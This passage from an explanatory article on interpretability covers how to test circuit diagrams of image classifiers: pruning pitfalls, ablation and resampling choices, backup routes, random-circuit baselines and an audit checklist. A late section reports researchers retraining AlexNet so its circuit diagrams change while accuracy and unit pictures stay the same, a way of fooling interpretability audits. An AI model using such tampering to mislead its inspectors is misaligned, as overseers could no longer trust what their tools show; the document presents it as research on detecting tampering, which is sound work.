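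In one task, the model completes sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her", according to the first name. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences whose two names had opposite genders. There, a circuit can also succeed by using the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun. When both names have the same gender, this shortcut always gives the wrong answer. The full model gave the right pronoun a probability of 81% in those cases, so it wasn't using the shortcut, but many of the circuits were.

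Drori also invented a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. No sensible model of English does this, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing "he" or "she". With thousands of nodes to keep or remove, a search can assemble a behaviour that the full model doesn't have.

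One cause is a normalisation step, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. Suppose the nodes in a circuit contribute 0.1 to the right answer, and the whole activation has length 1. If removing the other nodes shrinks the length to 0.2, normalisation turns the 0.1 into 0.5, making a minor contribution look decisive. Keeping the scale from the full model made the circuits much larger. Zhang's method prevents the same effect, which would otherwise have made the pruned vision transformers' circuits look simpler.

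In most of these experiments, Drori set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Drori thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits. The criticism concerns the search for circuits, not sparse training. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) avoids the search by examining individual weights. A language model writes a short account of when a weight matters, and the procedure checks the account on new text. The procedure succeeded for 17 to 35% of the non-zero weights in two sparse models and for 5 to 9% in two ordinary ones. Sparse training seems to make weights easier to explain, though most remain unexplained.

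### Returning to the network in use

A sparse model is a different network from the one people want to understand, and the two may close quotation marks correctly in different ways. Gao and colleagues tried to connect them with *bridges*, small trained maps that translate the activations of an ordinary model into those of a sparse one and back. They changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to its signal for a single one, then translated that change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second task, and they call these results preliminary.

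Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from the ordinary model instead. They approximate each table of weights by a product of two tables that consist mostly of zeros:

$$W \approx AB$$

Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a new intermediate unit that connects a few inputs to a few outputs. For example, if four inputs each connect to the same four outputs with a weight of 1, one intermediate unit can replace those 16 connections with four in and four out. The method chooses $A$ and $B$ so that $AB$ gives nearly the same outputs as $W$ on activations that actually occur.

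On several language models, including one with 27 billion parameters, Yan and colleagues' method matched the performance of transcoders with fewer connections and less than 1% of the data. Its intermediate units resemble the groups of parents from weight factorisation, and a reader would need pictures for them too. They are not neurons of the original model and have no ReLU of their own. Nobody has yet shown that the method gives readable diagrams of an image classifier.

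For a classifier already in use, pruning without retraining is the better starting point, because every remaining connection comes from that classifier. The caption should give the share of connections removed and how well the circuit matches the classifier on new photographs, including some unlike those used for pruning. If the network in the diagram had to be retrained or trained sparsely, the caption should name it as a separate network and give the accuracy of both networks. Zhang proposes training the same vision transformer from scratch with sparse weights and counting the nodes in its class circuits, which would show whether the benefits of sparse training outweigh its drawbacks for images.

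## Testing whether a finished chain is true of the network

A chain drawn up to "car" is a causal claim that the wheel and window detectors produce the car unit's response through the connections shown, and that this response raises the car logit. The pictures can fit together well even if the claim is false. Testing it requires first predicting, preferably with numbers, what should happen if it were true.

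In the invented car unit with two 3 × 3 grids, the window and wheel detectors together added 1.8 to the sum with windows above wheels, and took away 1.2 with the rows swapped. The diagram then leads to several predictions:

- An image with wheels above windows should not activate the unit.
- Cutting the connection from the wheel detector should lower the unit's sum by 0.9 on the normal arrangement.
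- Turning both grids upside down should make the unit respond to wheels above windows and stop responding to windows above wheels.
- Whenever the unit's activation falls, the car logit should fall with it.

Any of these could fail. For example, if cutting the wheel connection lowered the sum by only 0.1, wheels would be a minor input on that image, however clear the grid looks.

### Seven arguments about the curve detectors

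The curve detectors in layer mixed3b of InceptionV1 are the most thoroughly tested example. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these units detect curves, and note that the same arguments could be used to test other features.

| Argument | What the researchers found | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | Images constructed to activate the units reliably show curves | The unit |
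| Photographs | Strong activations come from curves at the expected angle, and moderate ones mostly from imperfect or slightly rotated curves | The unit |
| Synthetic images | Drawn curves activate the units only near the expected angle, and straight lines and sharp corners have no strong effect | The unit |
| Joint tuning | Rotating a photograph gradually switches one unit off and the next one on | The family of units |
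| Implementation | The weights from earlier units spell out a method for detecting curves | Connections from the parents |
| Use | Later units for circles, spirals and curved surfaces use the curve detectors as expected | Connections to the children |
| Reimplementation | A network with weights set by hand behaves much like the original | The connections as a whole |

The first four arguments would be just as strong if the units got their responses from completely different parents, so they can't rule out a diagram with correct labels and wrong lines. The arguments from implementation and use are based on the connections these lines represent, but they depend on someone judging that the weights look right, and many of the smaller weights remain unexplained.

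A follow-up study looked closely at one of the units, number 379. It is active in only about 11% of cases, and strong activations are much rarer. One of the researchers sorted more than 800 image patches by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing the wrong way. The labels separated cleanly by activation. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for about 55% of the unit's total activation over the dataset. The researchers explained the rest as labelling errors and noisy images, and in many of the patches labelled as unrelated, attributions showed faint curves that the labeller had missed. That explanation is reasonable, but for a large share of the unit's activation it depends on a second look at the images by people who already expected curves.

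Olah and colleagues accept that the seven arguments don't rule out a second kind of stimulus. They conclude only that any such stimulus must be rare or have a weaker effect.

Some of the arguments are harder to apply further up a chain. Two parameters aren't enough to draw a dog's head, so Olah and colleagues suggest rendering one from a 3D model at different angles. They expect the arguments based on weights to stay easy to apply in later layers, but this is only true where the units at both ends of a connection each have a single meaning.

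### The curve detectors built by hand

The last argument in the table is the most demanding. In *Curve Circuits*, the researchers built a new network from the rules they had inferred from the original network's weights. They wrote a small Python program to fill in the weights of hundreds of units over five layers, about 50,000 parameters. One researcher chose the values without looking at the original weights.

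The rules combine edge detectors into rough line detectors, then combine those into better line detectors and early curve detectors, which they combine into the final curve detectors. At each stage, the positive weights follow the shape the unit should detect, as in the original curve detectors. The rules for one angle also work for the others after a rotation, so a short program can fill in many weights.

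The researchers showed drawn curves to both sets of curve detectors. The artificial units approximated the natural ones over a range of radii and orientations, but they are less robust to changes in colour and texture.

A stricter test is to replace the natural units in InceptionV1 with the artificial ones. Neel Nanda writes in *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in interpretability, that this "(mostly)" recovered the original performance. Nanda also asks how much of that performance hand-set weights can recover and whether they can handle colour.

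"Mostly" is hard to interpret without knowing how much accuracy the network loses when it has no curve detectors. Suppose, using invented numbers, that accuracy is 69% with the natural detectors, 67% with none and 68.5% with the artificial ones. The artificial detectors then recover 1.5 of the 2 lost points, or 75%. If accuracy with no detectors were 68.4% instead, they would recover only about 17% of the loss.

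The hand-built network shows that the inferred rules are enough to detect curves, but not that InceptionV1 uses only those rules, because different weights can produce similar responses to the same drawings. Still, the rules came from InceptionV1's own weights, so they would be unlikely to work this well if they had little to do with how the original units work. No one has published a comparable reconstruction of a chain that runs all the way up to a class.

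### From drawn images to edited weights

Most diagrams will never be reconstructed by hand, but several other tests take less work. The easiest is usually to show the network synthetic images, which let the researcher change one property at a time, as photographs rarely do. Drawn curves activated some of the curve detectors up to 24 standard deviations above their average on the dataset. The researchers also drew angles to check whether the units responded to any shape with a suitable orientation. An angle had some effect when one of its sides lay along the curve that the unit detects, and the effect grew as the corner became rounder, as expected of a curve detector.

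The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in a curve's angle or radius sometimes changed the activation by several standard deviations, so the neuron's response is less smooth than the label "responds to curves" suggests.

Independent evidence supports units of this kind. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* tested single units of an image classifier the way physiologists test brain cells. Many units were selective for the curvature of a boundary wherever the shape appeared, to a degree approaching that of model examples from V4, an area of the primate visual cortex. But tests with synthetic images only show what a unit responds to, not which parents are responsible.

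Ablating a unit gives stronger evidence because it intervenes inside the network. DeepMind (2018) judged the importance of units in image classifiers by the resulting drop in performance. That drop includes the unit's effects through every path. Suppose a wheel detector adds 3 points to the car logit, 1 through the car unit and 2 through units that aren't in the diagram. Removing the detector lowers the logit by 3, but only 1 of those points comes through the link drawn in the diagram, so the test makes that link look stronger than it is.

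The test that matches what a chain's diagram shows is one that isolates the drawn link. One changes the wheel detector's signal only where it enters the car unit, while every other unit receives the original signal. The logit then falls by 1. Rajaram and colleagues blocked signals between selected units in this way, but for many connections at a time.

Editing the weights to produce a new behaviour is more convincing than removing part of the network, because many kinds of damage can make a network worse. If turning the car unit's two grids upside down makes the unit respond to wheels above windows, that is strong evidence that the grids determine the layout, since accidental damage would hardly ever produce that particular response. The prediction should also cover what stays the same. The wheel and window detectors, and any units that don't depend on the car unit, should behave exactly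 as before.

### What to put in place of the missing signal

An ablation can replace a unit's activation with zero, with its mean, or with the activation it had on a different photograph, which is called *resampling*. The three methods test slightly different things, as two invented parent units show. The first parent is always active, with an activation a of 3 on half of the photographs and 5 on the other half, and its child outputs ReLU(a − 2). The second has an activation of 0 on half of the photographs and 10 on the other half, and its child outputs ReLU(a − 6). Each parent has its higher activation on the photograph under study.

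| Parent's activation | Child of the always-active parent | Child of the on-off parent |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 4 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 2 | 0 |
| Resampled | 1 or 3, averaging 2 | 0 or 4, averaging 2 |

Setting the always-active parent to zero exaggerates its importance. Its activation never falls below 3 on any photograph, so its children may have come to depend on it as they would on a bias. Zeroing it removes that constant as well as the information it carries about the image.

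Replacing the parent's activation with its mean fixes this problem but creates another for the on-off parent, whose mean is 5, a value it never takes. This is too low for the child, which switches off just as it does with zero. Resampling takes the replacement activation from another photograph, so it uses only values that the parent produces. It needs more runs, because a single replacement photograph might by chance have almost the same activation as the original.

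In a convolutional network, the replacement also has to cover every position. Using a single mean for the whole channel gives the child a weak wheel signal everywhere, which may suit only some grids. Resampling a whole map from one photograph keeps the layout realistic. If several parents are resampled, taking all their maps from the same photograph avoids combinations that never occur, such as a lorry's wheels under a church's windows.

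The choice of replacement photographs matters too. To test whether the car unit needs wheels, one should replace the wheel detector's activation with its activation on photographs without wheels. Another photograph of a car would produce a similar activation, so the wheel detector would look unimportant even if the car unit relied on it.

None of the three is right for every purpose, so reporting two of them is useful. If zeroing a parent matters but resampling it does not, the parent probably supplies a constant level. Redwood Research developed a more ambitious form of resampling called *causal scrubbing*. It replaces activations throughout the network with ones from other inputs that the explanation implies are equivalent, so the behaviour should stay the same if the explanation is correct. Nanda lists applying it to the curve circuit as an open problem and expects it to be difficult,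 because precisely controlled images are much harder to create than controlled sentences.

### Parents with a backup

Even with a sensible replacement value, removing an important parent may change nothing. An earlier section described a child that needed only one of its two active parents, so removing one had no effect. A backup route can also stay inactive until the main route fails.

Suppose a unit $M$ reaches a child $c$ through a relay $R$, and also inhibits a backup unit $B$:

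$$R=\text{ReLU}(M),\quad B=\text{ReLU}(2-M),\quad c=R+B$$

When $M$ is 2, the relay is 2, the backup is 0 and the child is 2. Setting $M$ to zero switches the relay off, but it also removes the inhibition on the backup, which rises to 2 and keeps the child at 2. Judged by this ablation, $M$ contributes nothing to the child, although it supplied the child's whole response on the original image.

If we instead cut only the connection from the relay to the child, $M$ stays at 2, so the backup stays at 0 and the child falls to 0. The child also falls to 0 if we set $M$ to zero while holding the backup at its original value. These two tests measure what the drawn route contributes on this image, while plain ablation measures how well the network performs without $M$. Both measurements are useful, and a large gap between them is a sign of a backup.

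When both routes are active at once, one has to remove parents in pairs rather than cut a single connection. Ten parents form 45 pairs, which is manageable for a single child. For a long chain, one can start with pairs that respond to similar photographs, since they are the most likely to replace each other. The diagram should show any backup, perhaps with a dashed line, because otherwise readers will expect removing the main parent to disable the child.

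### Whether the drawn parts are enough, and whether they are needed

A test of *sufficiency* keeps the units and connections in the diagram and replaces everything else. If the child or the class still responds as before, those parts are enough to produce the response. A test of *necessity* replaces the parts in the diagram and keeps the rest. If the response disappears, it depended on them.

A diagram can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a network recognises 80% of the photographs of a class, 76% with only the drawn parts, and 74% with only the remaining parts. The diagram shows one way the network recognises the class, but the network also has another. If the last two figures were instead 12% and 15%, the drawn parts would be essential, but the diagram would be missing something else they rely on. For example, it might include a wheel detector but omit the other inputs to a car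 unit that acts as a logical AND. The unit needs the wheel detector's input but can't respond to it alone.

For sufficiency, it helps to measure accuracy with everything replaced as well, because guessing or a favourable bias can already give some correct answers. If $m$ stands for the accuracy or the logit, the share of the behaviour that the diagram recovers is

$$\frac{m(\text{drawn parts})-m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full network})-m(\text{nothing})}$$

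If the drawn parts alone classify 66% of photographs correctly, compared with 80% for the full network and 10% with nothing kept, they recover 56 of the 70 percentage points between nothing and the full network, or 80%. The drawn parts and the full network can have matching totals but behave differently, because the drawn parts may recognise some photographs that the full network gets wrong and miss others that it gets right. Comparing their answers photograph by photograph reveals these differences.

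Testing a circuit on its own can also hide missing inhibition. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* suggests that the full network must use inhibition to settle competition between interfering pathways. A circuit for one class may lack the inhibition it would need there, yet still work well when the pathways for other classes are silent. One can check for this by using photographs that also contain objects from rival classes.

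The circuits of different classes can overlap, by more than 99% for some pairs in the same study. If removing the circuit for "car" also ruins the classification of "truck", "cat" and "strawberry", the diagram may show general machinery that every class uses. A test of necessity should therefore measure how removing a circuit affects its own class and a few others, both similar and different.

### Comparing with random circuits

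Removing any 50 units will usually do some damage, and keeping any half of a network may preserve some accuracy. Comparing the drawn circuit with random circuits of the same size shows how much of the result is due to the choice of parts. If removing the drawn circuit lowers accuracy by 30 points and removing random ones lowers it by 28 on average, the test gives little evidence that the drawn circuit matters more than others of its size.

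For a fair comparison, the random circuits must be similar enough to the drawn one. They should have the same number of units or connections in each layer, because removing 20 units from a narrow layer can do more harm than removing 20 from a wide one. If the circuits are made of connections, each random circuit should also form complete paths, or the drawn circuit will automatically have an advantage in the sufficiency test. Ideally, the random units should also be about as active on the photographs as the drawn ones, because inactive units are too easy to outperform.

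The number of random circuits limits how much one can conclude. If the drawn circuit were itself random, it would have a 1 in 100 chance of doing better than all of 99 random circuits, and a 1 in 5 chance of doing better than all of four.

Beating random circuits doesn't prove that the circuit explains the network, because the search tries many combinations and keeps those that work, whereas a random circuit is just one combination picked by chance. Researchers have found subnetworks of untrained networks that classify images quite well with their random weights unchanged. A search can therefore create a behaviour by leaving out parts of a network, much as Drori's search did for a nonsense task. A stricter comparison is to run the whole search on a copy of the network with random weights, which shows how good a diagram the search can produce when the network has learned nothing.

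### A network altered to change its circuits

All these tests assume that nobody has altered the network to give misleading results. Geirhos and colleagues altered networks so that their units produced false pictures, and *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky, 2024) later extended this to the connections between units.

They first tried a milder alteration, training AlexNet further to change both the top photographs and the constructed images for a whole layer. Accuracy fell only from 56.5% to 56.0%. They used Hamblin and colleagues' pruning method to find the circuits leading to these units, and the circuits had mostly survived. In the example they show, at least half of the channels drawn in each earlier layer remained. When they kept only 30% of the parameters, the unit's original picture returned. Comparing a unit's picture before and after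 pruning may therefore reveal this kind of tampering.

Next they targeted the circuits. The further training kept the network's predictions and the chosen unit's picture close to the originals, but changed which earlier connections received the highest scores. They did this separately for ten units in each of three layers of AlexNet, and accuracy barely changed. Circuits from the altered network reproduced the unit's original responses about as well as circuits from the untouched network, as long as more than half of the parameters remained.

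The new diagrams, however, had few channels in common with the old ones, and the new ranking of the connections was only weakly related to the old ranking, except in the unit's own layer. Nanfack and colleagues thought both versions looked plausible. For one unit that seemed to detect round objects with a vertical axis, the new diagram just had more circular patterns.

The alteration was less effective on many circuits at once. When it targeted 30 units in one layer together, the old and new rankings still had a correlation of around 0.6 in the earlier layers, and one of the two circuits shown had hardly changed. Accuracy fell slightly, to 55.8%.

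The result could mean two things. The altered network may produce the same response through different parents, in which case each diagram is true of its own network. Or the original parents may still contribute much of the response despite receiving lower scores, in which case the new diagram is false. Cutting the original parents' connections in the altered network would help show which is right. In both cases, a familiar picture at the top, unchanged accuracy and a sensible-looking set of parts are not enough to establish the connections underneath.

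The experiment shows that a diagram made for one version of a classifier may not fit another version after further training, even if the two perform identically. An auditor should therefore recompute the diagram from the exact weights in use. The experiment doesn't show that diagrams of ordinary networks are wrong, since ordinary training doesn't deliberately lower connection scores.

### A checklist for someone else's diagram

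| What to check | The failure it would catch |
|---|---|
| Someone who hasn't seen the activations can use each label to predict responses to new, less extreme photographs | A label that fits only the strongest activations |
| The caption states what share of the child's sum the drawn parents supply | Many small, omitted weights that do most of the work |
| Synthetic images with the right parts in the wrong places don't activate the child | A unit that responds to the parts in any arrangement, or to something that accompanies them |
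| Cutting each connection changes the child by roughly the predicted amount, with more than one replacement value | A large weight that is rarely in use, or a parent that only supplies a constant |
| The tests include pairs of parents, and cuts that leave possible backups unchanged | An important parent that looks unimportant because another takes over |
| The drawn parts work without the rest, and the rest fails without them | A diagram with missing parts, or one route presented as the only one |
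| The results are clearly better than those of random circuits with similar size, layers and activity | Damage that almost any removal would cause |
| The tests use photographs that played no part in choosing the connections | A circuit built around accidental details of one sample |
| The diagram comes from the exact version of the network in use | Connections that changed while the accuracy and the pictures stayed the same |
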